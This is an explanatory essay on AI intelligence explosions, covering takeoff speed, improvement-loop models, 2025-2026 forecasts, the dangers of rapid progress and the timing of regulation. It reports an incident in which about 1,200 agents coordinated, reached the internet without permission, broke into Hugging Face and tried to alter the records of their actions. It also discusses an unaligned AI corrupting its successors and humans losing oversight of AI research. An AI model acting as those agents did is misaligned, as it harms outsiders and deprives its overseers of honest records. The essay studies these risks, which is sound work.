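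Computing power is growing quickly even without much help from AI. Davidson and colleagues report that the world's stock of it for AI has doubled every seven months since 2022, so it more than triples each year. Few people therefore expect the supply of chips to stay fixed, and researchers assume it does in order to test whether software progress could explode by itself. But Cunningham and colleagues warn that shortages of electricity or capital, or a sluggish wider economy, may slow the growth in computing power. If that happened before AI could do much to increase the supply, computing power would limit progress more tightly just as automated researchers became plentiful.

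More chips might also relieve the bottleneck less than one would expect. In Whitfill and Wu's frontier-experiments model, the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run limits its research. If the company doubles both its chips and the size of its largest training runs, each experiment needs twice the computing power, so the number of experiments stays the same. The bigger runs would directly produce a more capable model, but the company would not find new algorithms any faster unless that model also made each experiment more informative. To run more experiments, the company would have to hold back on training bigger models, which is a hard choice if its competitors are not doing the same.

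## How fast and how far capabilities could grow

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff would take months, weeks or less, so most of it would be over before governments or other companies could respond. A slow takeoff would take years, and people would live with AI slightly better than human researchers well before AI became vastly better. There is no agreed boundary between the two, and even a slow takeoff of five years would be far quicker than the Industrial Revolution.

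### The dispute over takeoff speed

In 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated takeoff at length on the blog Overcoming Bias, disagreeing as much about who would pull ahead as about speed. Yudkowsky thought a single project might build an AI that could improve its own design and overtake the rest of the world within weeks or even hours. He called this "FOOM". The introduction to Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) notes that people in AI still use the word for a fast takeoff. Hanson expected progress to come from many small improvements, which companies would buy and copy from each other, so no project would get very far ahead. But he also thought the whole economy might eventually double every few weeks or months.

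According to the interview study *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), Yudkowsky later defined an intelligence explosion as what happens when investing thinking power in better thinking brings accelerating returns. Estimates of *r* are attempts to measure something similar.

In his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that intelligence depends on a body, a culture and accumulated tools as well as a brain, so improving the brain alone would soon run into limits elsewhere. He also pointed out that science already improves itself, because discoveries give scientists better tools, yet its progress has stayed roughly steady despite huge increases in scientists and money. The second argument is stronger, but it only partly applies to AI, because better AI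 software adds researchers, unlike a discovery in physics.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defined the dispute more precisely in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. In a slow takeoff, the world's economic output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because, before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which will already have large effects.

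Events since then fit his argument better than his definition. AI took on research work gradually, starting with code, as he would have expected. But world output grows by about 3% a year, and doubling it in four years would require about 19% a year. If an intelligence explosion came in 2027, it would follow several years of visible warning but still count as a fast takeoff by the 2018 definition, because world output would not have had time to double first.

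### Growth in steps

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous. When *r* is above 1, it predicts that software quality will reach infinity on a definite date. If the 17-month calculation continued past its ninth doubling, for example, the twentieth doubling would take about 19 hours, and infinitely many doublings would be complete by month 19. Mathematicians call this a singularity. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects it to happen literally. Something would stop the growth first, and he tries to identify it in his paper.

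Ord points out that real feedback builds in steps. If a microphone is 30 metres from its speaker, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach it, so the volume rises in steps of that length. Those steps are too short to matter for most purposes. In AI they may last months or years, because an improvement adds nothing to later research until developers have built it into the system that does the research. Ord calls the time taken by one trip around the loop the generation time.

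If each generation of AI takes a fixed time to produce, capability stays finite on every date, however quickly the gains grow, because only a finite number of generations fit before that date and each adds a finite amount. Suppose a company's models improve by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. Capability would still be finite on every date if this pattern continued forever, although the equation economists usually use for such super-exponential growth would have it reach infinity by a finite date.

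Reaching infinity requires loops that get shorter quickly enough. If they take 12 months, then 6, 3, 1.5 and so on, infinitely many fit into 24 months. If they take 12 months, then 6, 4, 3, 2.4 and so on (12 divided by the loop's number), each is still shorter than the last, but the total time grows without limit. Ord calls the requirement that the total time be finite the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's puzzles about completing infinitely many steps.

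The gains must also add up without limit, though each can be smaller than the last. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on are enough, because their sum eventually passes any number. The hypothetical machines that scored 100, 150 and 175 on a scale of design ability don't meet this condition, because their scores never reach 200. Ord proves that growth in steps reaches infinity in finite time if and only if it meets both conditions, so even very large gains can't make up for loops that shorten too slowly.

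The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a process of this kind in 1985. Suppose AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and speed reaches infinity after four years. Ord says this is unrealistic because chips get harder to improve and factories take time to build. But it shows that the explosion comes from the shrinking time between doublings, since each loop brings the same doubling.

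Most forecasts use doubling times, which can't show whether each loop of self-improvement is getting shorter. A loop that takes one month and doubles capability has the same doubling time as one that takes two months and quadruples it. If the gains from each loop kept growing, the doubling time could fall towards zero while the loop stayed the same length.

Super-exponential growth could transform the world within a few years even though no real process reaches infinity. The theorem is useful mainly for drawing attention to how short a loop can get. Ord thinks developers are very unlikely to be able to bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. If each loop produces the same percentage gain, the growth rate stops rising once the loops can't get any shorter.

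### What shorter loops would do

If a feedback loop produces a new generation of AI every three months, and each generation is 30% more capable than the last, capability grows by a factor of 1.3⁴, or about 2.9, every year. This is ordinary exponential growth, and its rate stays constant.

Now suppose each loop is 10% shorter than the one before, because better AI works faster, but no loop can take less than a month.

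| Loop | Length in months | Months since the start | Capability (start = 1) | Growth per year at this pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 2.9-fold |
| 4 | 2.2 | 10.3 | 2.9 | 4.2-fold |
| 8 | 1.4 | 17.1 | 8.2 | 9-fold |
| 11 | 1.05 | 20.6 | 17.9 | 20-fold |
| 12 | 1.0 | 21.6 | 23.3 | 23-fold |

In the model, capability grows 18-fold in the first 20.6 months, compared with 33 months if every loop took three months. By then the loops have reached their minimum length of one month, and capability grows about 23-fold a year from that point. It reaches about 190 times its starting level at month 30, when it would have become infinite without the one-month minimum.

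The growth rate depends heavily on the minimum length of an improvement loop. If each loop made systems 30% more capable, growth would level off at about 4.8-fold a year with a two-month minimum, but would reach more than 500-fold a year if loops could shrink to half a month. Neither figure is a forecast, because nobody knows the gain per loop, and "30% more capable" depends on the scale used to measure capability.

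Shorter loops also help less if they bring smaller gains. A monthly loop that improves the model by 9% each time produces about the same annual growth as a three-month loop that improves it by 30%. A company that trains new models more often but improves them less each time may not progress any faster.

### The time it takes to train a model

Training time may set the minimum length of each loop of AI improvement. Suppose a company needs three months to find improvements and build them into a new design, and another three months to train the model. If AI researchers could do the first part overnight, the loop would shrink from six months to about three. With a 30% gain per loop, annual growth would rise from 1.7-fold to at most 2.9-fold. The AI researchers could use the training time to prepare further improvements, which might make each loop's gain larger, but they would have to work without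 the model still in training.

More efficient algorithms could shorten training. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a company could train an equally good model a year later in about two weeks instead of three months. But the company has to divide that improvement between training faster and training a better model, and competition will often push it towards the better model. Using more chips for each training run would also save time, but it would leave fewer for experiments and for running AI researchers.

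Ord discusses a scenario from Eth and Davidson in which AI repeatedly speeds up the training of its successors. Eth and Davidson don't suggest that this could continue indefinitely, and Ord expects training time to reach a minimum that can't be reduced further.

A quicker route is to keep the existing model and improve its post-training. Kaplan's figures on pretraining loss suggest that much of the recent progress came from this later stage, so a company can often complete a loop without training a new model from scratch. Agents can already do some of this work. Clark's *Automating AI Research* describes PostTrainBench, a test in which agents post-train small open models to do better on other benchmarks. By April 2026 the best agents scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for versions made by professional researchers. The comparison was demanding because those researchers worked at leading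 companies and had made their versions for release.

Some loops are even shorter. An agent can rewrite its own scaffold, the instructions and tools around the model, in seconds, though Ord expects such gains to run out quickly if the model doesn't change. Other loops are much longer. Replacing the current method of printing the finest patterns on chips could take decades. An intelligence explosion would probably involve many loops of different lengths, and the quick ones would run out of improvements to make unless the slow ones opened up more.

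It is hard to tell whether the loops are already getting shorter. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reported that design cycles were shrinking, but gave no figures. Clark lists code-speed test scores for four Anthropic models, dated May 2025, November 2025, February 2026 and April 2026, so the gaps shrink from six months to three to two. However, the list leaves out other models Anthropic released in that period, and successive releases may share the same pretraining. Measuring generation time properly would require knowing how long an improvement takes to reach the models that do the next round of research.

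### From human speed to a plateau

Ord describes a course he finds plausible, in which capability first grows exponentially at a human pace while people do the research. As AI does more of the work, each cycle of improvement gets shorter and growth becomes super-exponential. Once the cycles can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, now at machine speed. Finally, capability approaches some limit and levels off.

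The higher that limit is, the longer the machine-speed period lasts. In the example above, capability is 18 times its starting level when growth stops accelerating. From that point, AI would take about four months to reach a limit of 50 times the starting level, or about 15 months to reach a limit of 1,000 times. In practice, growth would slow before reaching the limit, so both periods would be somewhat longer.

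Nobody knows how capable AI could become through an intelligence explosion. Ord lists several reasons why the process might stop long before AI was close to perfectly rational or all-knowing, as people sometimes assume it would be. The best possible program for today's chips could fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network could fall short of the best possible program. Training data might lack information about some subjects, particularly knowledge that people never write down. The first AI to begin the process might also have a weakness that it could not overcome. Different explosions could therefore end at different levels, depending on where they began.

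Even an AI that reasoned perfectly would need experiments to learn facts about the world, and it could not predict a chaotic system very far ahead. These limits are a reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion would produce an all-powerful AI, though they don't imply that AI would stop near human level.

The choice of scale can also make growth look more dramatic than it is. Suppose an agent makes one mistake every ten hours, later one every thousand hours, and finally none at all. The average time between its mistakes has gone to infinity, but its accuracy has only risen to 100%. Ord points out that METR's time horizon behaves similarly. An AI with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task METR uses, but it might still be less creative than a person or need far more examples to learn something new.

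The choice of scale matters less for whether growth has a singularity than for whether it is super-exponential. Steady exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but growth that reaches infinity in finite time still does so on that scale. This doesn't help much in practice, because past data cannot establish that growth will continue to infinity. Even if researchers showed that *r* is above 1 today, slower returns or a minimum loop length could stop the acceleration later. An *r* below 1 today would not rule out a later explosion either.

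### What researchers expected in 2025

Field and colleagues invited 182 AI researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Seven had published on AI-assisted research or the debate about an intelligence explosion, eight had taken part in relevant conference workshops, and ten came through recommendations and professional contacts. The group included seven researchers at leading AI companies, four who had left such companies, nine academics, three people from elsewhere in industry and two from nonprofits.

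Seventeen people described much the same path, in which AI gets good at programming, then takes over parts of research, and eventually runs whole projects. One company researcher thought a model that was really good at coding would already be very good at machine learning research. Fifteen distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the main difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. These views have held up well, since agents in 2026 are still much better at running experiments than at choosing them.

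Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics were more likely to expect major obstacles. Only two of the 25 interviewees clearly dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement, but 16 mentioned technical constraints that made them doubt explosive growth. Computing power was the most common constraint, coming up in 11 interviews.

To explain the difference, company researchers said they had watched AI overcome one supposed barrier after another, and that their leaders encouraged them to discuss recursive self-improvement. Some academics said their colleagues expected them to be sceptical, and one said that anyone who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics replied that AI companies have investors to impress. People who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join those companies. The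 four former company researchers had mixed views on how clear the path was, which might suggest that inside knowledge only partly explains the difference, but four people are too few to be sure.

These numbers are a poor guide to opinion across the field. Only about one in seven invited researchers took part, and some came through contacts at a training programme for AI safety researchers, so the sample may over-represent people worried about AI. That matters most for the finding that 20 of the 25 ranked automated AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. The comparison between companies and universities is more useful because the researchers gave reasons for their views.

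The wording was also loose. The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as improvement that gets faster each time and results in "exponential growth", which confuses exponential with super-exponential growth. Semafor later reported that all but two of the 25 interviewees said automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion. The study made the weaker claim that all but two were comfortable discussing, or at least speculating about, an intelligence explosion as the natural consequence of automation.

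### Forecasts in 2026

The most prominent forecasts of 2026 are mostly about when AI will take over AI research. How fast progress would be after that is a separate question, though many forecasters answer both at once.

In May, Clark gave about a 60% chance that a frontier model would train its own successor by the end of 2028, but only 30% for 2027. He bases his case on rapid gains across many benchmarks. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of published papers from their code, the best score on the hardest tasks rose from about 21% in September 2024 to more than 95% in December 2025. On MLE-Bench, a set of machine learning competitions, the best score rose from 17% to 64% in 16 months. He also thinks AI could advance itself without radical new ideas, though more slowly than with them.

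The lack of such ideas was also why Clark gave 2027 a lower chance. In May he could cite only modest signs of creativity. A Gemini model directed at about 700 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős had produced 13 solutions, and the mathematicians working with it thought one was interesting. If no model trains its successor by the end of 2028, Clark will conclude that the current approach has some fundamental deficiency.

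Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes Dwarkesh Patel as saying that by November an AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, in 88 hours. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030 and thinks it's plausible as early as 2027. He argues that AI research resembles mathematics because both contain many fairly easy discoveries that a capable and extremely persistent researcher could make.

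The comparison with mathematics is good for parts of AI research, such as making code faster. It is weaker for new training methods, because quick, small tests don't reliably predict what happens at full scale. Even if AI became as inventive in AI research as it is in mathematics, the time each research cycle takes would still limit how fast its inventions could build on each other. Patel accepts in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that current models have serious weaknesses, repeating his long-held view that they lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result.

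METR's assessment of Anthropic changed several forecasts in the same month. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast for the AI Futures Project that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. By this they mean roughly the point when a company would rather have its AI researchers and no human ones than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Lifland's own median for the superhuman researcher had been about 2030.

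Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's findings that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. Their new forecasts varied with the method. Extending the trend in Anthropic's automation index pointed to late 2027, and extending employees' reports of their own productivity pointed to mid-2028. Their full model gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up. Also requiring the speed-up to have been only 1.2-fold in May moved that date later.

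The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the figures come from one company. If the true speed-up were at the low end of METR's range, there would be much less reason for the change. A model that assigned such a low probability to what happened may also be wrong in other ways, and Lifland and colleagues could not confidently explain why it had failed.

Mowshowitz thinks the new forecasts move in the right direction but some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also asks why anyone needed METR's report to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their progress.

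In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, who was known for expecting a slow takeoff, now gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow. His view of how takeoff works may not have changed. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), observes that Christiano might have given a similar picture in 2016, apart from the timing.

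Others expect much less from the same progress. In September, Naam argued that AI still automated only short pieces of research, that returns were diminishing, that faster progress would need far more chips and money, and that there was no sign of acceleration yet. METR's assessment has since weakened the last argument, at least for Anthropic, but not the others. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, agrees that within a few years models will be superhuman at the engineering needed to run large numbers of chips. He expects this to make experiments much easier without making the models "dramatically different in nature". He suspects that researchers who expect AI to overtake them soon are extrapolating from its skill at engineering.

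In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI Futures forecasters, disagree about how fast and how far AI capabilities could grow. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040. He thinks the evidence is too weak to make it likely that AI working with a fixed supply of chips and real-world data could improve its own software by many orders of magnitude before the gains ran out.

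Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027 at slightly above 50%, and thinks progress will then probably accelerate a lot. He expects faster research to soon remove weaknesses such as models' need for large amounts of data to learn something new. Erdil is more sceptical of this step than of the abilities of the next few models. He expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online store for PC games, and control a robot that folds laundry at roughly human speed.

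## Whether faster growth would itself be dangerous

Faster progress could be dangerous even if it led to the same AI capabilities, because some protective measures take a fixed amount of time. Suppose that at today's pace, AI that could help someone design a dangerous virus is three years away, and that a country needs two years to build factories that can make vaccines quickly. The factories would open a year before the AI arrived. If progress were ten times as fast, the AI would arrive in less than four months, and the country would be without that protection for about 20 months.

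Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades, saving some people who would otherwise die waiting for them. But they also say it could increase the risks of advanced AI by giving society less time to adapt, causing people to lose oversight of AI research, and allowing a company or government with a small lead to gain overwhelming power.

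Some critics doubt that rapid growth is coming. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa sees no cause for concern in Anthropic's figures on AI-written code. He thinks they show a helpful technology and not "a great leap". His objection is to the forecast, so it doesn't settle how dangerous rapid growth would be if it happened.

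### Less time to adapt

Lost time matters most where AI speeds up a threat more than the protection against it. Chan and colleagues apply this to viruses and vaccines. AI could help people design both, but only the virus would then spread by itself. Suppose it takes six months to design either one, and another year to make and deliver the vaccine. If AI cut the design time to a day, the vaccine would still take a year, only a third less than before.

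The attacker's work doesn't end with a design either. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists who expect AI to change society gradually, point out in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that an attacker also has to obtain materials, find specialised equipment and learn practical skills that people rarely write down. AI speeds up these steps much less than it speeds up design, and governments can obstruct them in advance, for example by screening orders for synthetic biology products. The contrast between viruses and vaccines is therefore strongest once a virus has started to spread.

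Faster progress could also mean larger jumps between releases, which Ord argues would remove society's chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. If a company released a model every three months and progress became ten times as fast, each release would bring as much improvement as two and a half years bring now. The company might go straight from a model that could barely help with a cyberattack to one that could carry it out alone, without the minor attacks that might have prompted better defences. It could keep the jumps small by releasing a model every nine days, but then people would have only nine days to learn from each one.

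Testing inside the company could replace some of this experience, but users often find problems that testers miss. Narayanan and Kapoor describe one such case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). An early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations, apparently because its developers had not expected conversations to last more than a few turns.

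### Losing oversight of the research

While people do most AI research, they can notice problems as they go. Chan and colleagues warn that as AI takes over this work, people could lose the opportunity to find problems and the expertise to fix them. Companies could have other AI systems check the work, but nobody yet knows how to make such checks reliable, and recent generations of AI have become harder to oversee.

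Faster progress also increases how much a company gives up by pausing to check its agents' work. At ten times today's pace, a one-week pause would lose as much progress as the company now makes in ten weeks, and a competitor that skipped the inspection would gain that much ground. Human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, so there is a temptation to do less of it even without an intelligence explosion.

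An AI that helps build its successor could also pass on its flaws. Ord worries that a single unaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, could deliberately corrupt every later system. An AI could also pass on flaws unintentionally. Anthropic describes a possible future in which the rare misbehaviour of today's models compounds as they build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control.

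Inherited flaws need not accumulate, because developers might remove them faster than new ones arise. Anthropic also acknowledges that well-aligned models might solve problems that people have not. If each generation of models had 20% more hidden flaws than the last, the number would double in about four generations, whereas if each had 20% fewer, it would fall by more than half. Nobody has measured which is closer to the truth. During an intelligence explosion, four generations that now take two years might take only a few months, which would leave developers much less time to find out whether flaws were increasing.

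A 2026 incident cited by Chan and colleagues is evidence that AI agents can escape supervision inside a company. About 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work separately on security tests, but they coordinated with each other, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to alter the records of what they had done. The incident shows that an AI system can harm outsiders before its developer releases it, but not that faster research caused the failure or that the agents passed anything on to later models.

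### From a small lead to a decisive one

Countries, companies and branches of government can restrain each other only while none of them can vastly outthink the rest. Chan and colleagues fear that an intelligence explosion would end this mutual restraint. A state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, especially in cyberspace. Within a country, a small group with secret access to the best systems might use them to manipulate important decision-makers. If AI later ran much of the government, anyone trying to seize power would need fewer people to cooperate.

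The usual reply is that rivals catch up quickly. Kapoor and Narayanan think adversaries, particularly states, can match the most advanced systems within months. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models, which anyone can download, are about four months behind the best closed ones.

But a gap of a few months would matter much more during an intelligence explosion because, as Ord points out, faster progress widens the difference in capability between a leader and a rival that stays the same number of months behind. At ten times today's pace, a four-month gap would equal 40 months of progress at the current rate. The gap in months could also grow if the leader kept its best models for its own research, because rivals would have less to copy. It could shrink if the main discoveries leaked, or if everyone faced the same shortage of chips.

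If many groups quickly copied the leader's abilities, no group could easily dominate the others, but more potential attackers would have those abilities.

A lead also doesn't automatically bring control. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it did not turn that monopoly into lasting dominance. It had few bombs at first and needed aircraft to deliver them. A government with far better AI might likewise have to wait for factories to build the weapons its AI had designed. Cyberattacks would involve much less waiting, which is probably why Chan and colleagues single out cyberspace.

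Fear of a decisive lead could be dangerous even if nobody ever gained one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that the possibility of an intelligence explosion could be enough to set off an intense arms race. Each government would be unsure how far ahead its rivals were, and might hand more military decisions to AI, including nuclear ones, to avoid falling behind. Chan and colleagues add that a rival might threaten or launch an attack before the leader pulled away. Because these dangers depend on what governments believe, they could arise from a false belief that an explosion was near.

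### Whether AI would speed up defence too

If AI accelerated protective work as much as threats, faster progress would be much less worrying. This is most plausible in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders both work mainly with software. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that giving defenders powerful AI often improves their position, because they can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before anyone attacks.

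There is a good precedent for defenders benefiting from tools that attackers can also use. Automated tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail, have for years been better than people at finding some kinds of flaw. Anyone could download them, including criminals, yet they became a standard part of defence. Defenders also had the advantage of knowing their own systems better than an attacker did.

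AI has made finding software flaws much faster, but repairs have not kept up. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, an Anthropic security programme, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software. Anthropic reports that the bottleneck in cyber defence is now patching vulnerabilities rather than finding them. AI can help write a patch, but an organisation still has to test it and install it on machines in use. Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk, and acknowledge that earlier transitions were painful. For a time, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Defenders eventually recovered, but they had years to do it. If progress were much faster, a new kind of attack might arrive before they had dealt with the last one.

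AI could also speed up research on making AI safe, as the Claude agents did in their small experiment on supervising stronger models. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI might help society make decisions faster too, and cite a study in which AI helped groups find common ground.

Safety research would probably not speed up as much as capabilities research, because a computer can easily score how fast a training program runs, but not whether a model will behave well in situations nobody has tested. A company could make up for this by assigning more of its agents to safety research, but that would slow its other work.

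AI might also become superhuman in a few fields, such as mathematics and cybersecurity, long before it did in general. Chan and colleagues say this might give society more time to respond. The extra time would help against dangers that require broad ability, such as an AI that could run a country's economy or outwit its government. It would help much less against cyberattacks, since AI is likely to excel at cybersecurity early. AI could also excel early at AI research, in which case the feedback loop could begin before AI had general ability.

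### Which dangers slow adoption would delay

The most developed case against worrying about speed is that AI affects the world only when people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing better AI methods, developing useful products, and the slow adoption of those products by people and organisations. They expect AI's economic effects to take decades, even if laboratory progress becomes arbitrarily fast.

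Electricity is their main historical example. Factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric motors and gained little. The large gains came about 40 years after the first central power station, once owners had rearranged factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Better motors would not have removed the need for these changes.

Safety concerns can slow adoption further. The program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars also improve through feedback, but took more than two decades to develop because companies could not let unsafe cars practise freely on public roads. Hospitals also have reason to be cautious. One widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice.

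Narayanan extended the argument to self-improving AI in a conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He takes recursive self-improvement seriously but denies that it would automatically lead to superintelligence or a transformed economy. One of his examples is medicine, where clinical trials can take 10 to 15 years. He also reports that the accuracy of AI agents rose dramatically over about two years, while their reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. An employer can't safely hand a job to an agent that usually succeeds but sometimes deletes the company's database.

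*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that because experiments take time, governments should worry more about what AI systems know and what actions they can take than about how intelligent they are. If this is right, even an extremely intelligent AI might need years to develop a revolutionary weapon. It could still do harm in the meantime with existing knowledge and ordinary computer access.

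These arguments are persuasive about jobs and medicine, but not every danger depends on millions of people adopting AI.

| Danger | Who would have to use the AI | Would slow adoption delay it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mass unemployment | Employers across the economy | Yes |
| Accidents in medicine or transport | Hospitals and transport companies | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | A single attacker | No |
| Biological attacks | A single attacker with materials and laboratory skills | No, though the physical steps take time |
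| Loss of control over AI research | A single developer | No |
| A decisive military lead | A single government | Partly, because its armed forces would have to adopt new methods |

Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this argument. The journalist Derek Thompson had praised their account of AI's slow effect on jobs but was much more worried about its dangers. In reply, they agreed that an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process by which organisations adopt AI. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. *AI as Normal Technology* also explicitly excludes military AI, so it can't settle whether one government could gain a decisive lead.

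*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that controlling AI without first making its goals match ours "doesn't even seem particularly hard". It reasons that developers can monitor AI systems, audit them and give them only the access they need for each task, and that a system that misbehaved would fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this, along with the claim that advanced AI would spread slowly.

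Restricting access is good advice however fast AI progresses, but an AI system that does research needs a lot of access to be useful, since it has to run code, use many chips and change how new models are trained. The argument about minor jobs also assumes that each system stays in them long enough for people to notice its faults, but a developer in a hurry could give a new model important research work within days of training it.

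Market pressure may not do much to make AI companies careful inside the laboratory either. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that Waymo, which reportedly has a strong safety culture, became the leader in self-driving cars, while its less cautious competitor Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. But a crash is public, and people can easily tell whose car caused it. If an AI company's agents put a hidden flaw into its next model, customers might not find out for years, and until then the company would look more successful than its cautious rivals.

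In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 joint statement in Asterisk, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with Kokotajlo, Lifland and a third forecaster that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic. The three forecasters had earlier published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. Narayanan and Kapoor still expected a shortage of real-world data, among other things, to prevent such improvement. But they acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this would be more likely if companies achieved recursive self-improvement.

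Narayanan and Kapoor think comparisons with nuclear weapons are misleading except for military AI, and prefer to compare AI accidents with accidents at nuclear power stations. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, partly because an accident at a power station does most of its damage nearby. A country that let hospitals use unsafe AI would likewise harm mainly its own patients. An accident in AI research might not stay so local. For example, another company's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

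The main danger of nuclear weapons was that a government would use them or that more countries would get them. Tests and accidents also did harm, but a better warhead design threatened no one until it was built. An AI company, by contrast, can use a new model as soon as training ends, and one of its first uses may be to help build the next model.

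## When to regulate

Governments took more than two decades to agree on the main international rules for nuclear weapons. If AI progress speeds up as quickly as it does in some forecasting models, governments will have far less time to agree on rules for AI, and those rules will have to cover research that companies do in private.

### The nuclear record

In June 1946, ten months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for controlling nuclear technology. An international authority would own or manage everything that could lead to a bomb, starting with the uranium mines. The United States would give up its bombs once the authority was running, and no country could use a veto to escape punishment for cheating. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first and refused to give up its veto. The talks had effectively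 failed by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

The next attempt was more modest. President Eisenhower proposed an international agency in December 1953, and the International Atomic Energy Agency came into being in July 1957. It helps countries use nuclear technology for civilian purposes and sends inspectors to check that they don't divert material to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in March 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

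The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature nearly 23 years after Hiroshima. By then five countries had tested nuclear weapons, and the record explosive yield had not risen for seven years. The main controls therefore came after the fastest growth. The world had that much time partly because few countries could produce enriched uranium or plutonium, and partly because each new design took years of human work. It was also lucky that the Cuban missile crisis, almost six years before the treaty, did not lead to nuclear war.

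Starting earlier would not necessarily have helped. Baruch made his proposal when only one country had the bomb, and it failed because neither side trusted the other. An early agreement on AI could fail for the same reason.

National law moved faster. In August 1946, less than a year after the war ended, Congress put American nuclear research under a civilian commission. This was fairly easy because the government already owned the laboratories and factories. AI companies own theirs, so the European Union's AI Act is probably a better guide to how long rules take. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the EU then "scrambled" to modify the act to cover generative models. The Commission's power to fine the makers of general-purpose models took effect only in August 2026, more than five years after the proposal.

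### Eighteen months and seventeen months

Most measures in the draft SAFE AI Act, the strongest AI bill now before the US Congress, would start 18 months after it became law, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, AI progress would reach ten times its present pace in about the same time, 17 months.

The two periods start from different events. The 18 months begin when the bill becomes law. The 17 months begin only when AI does all of the work of AI research, which it does not do yet, and the figure assumes that returns to research effort are well above 1. What matters is the gap between the two starting dates. Suppose Congress passed the act in July 2027, so that most of its measures began in January 2029. On the same assumptions, the pace of progress by then would depend on when full automation came:

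| Date of full automation | Months before the rules start | Pace of AI progress when they start |
|---|---|---|
| July 2027 | 18 | More than 10 times today's |
| January 2028 | 12 | Nearly 3 times |
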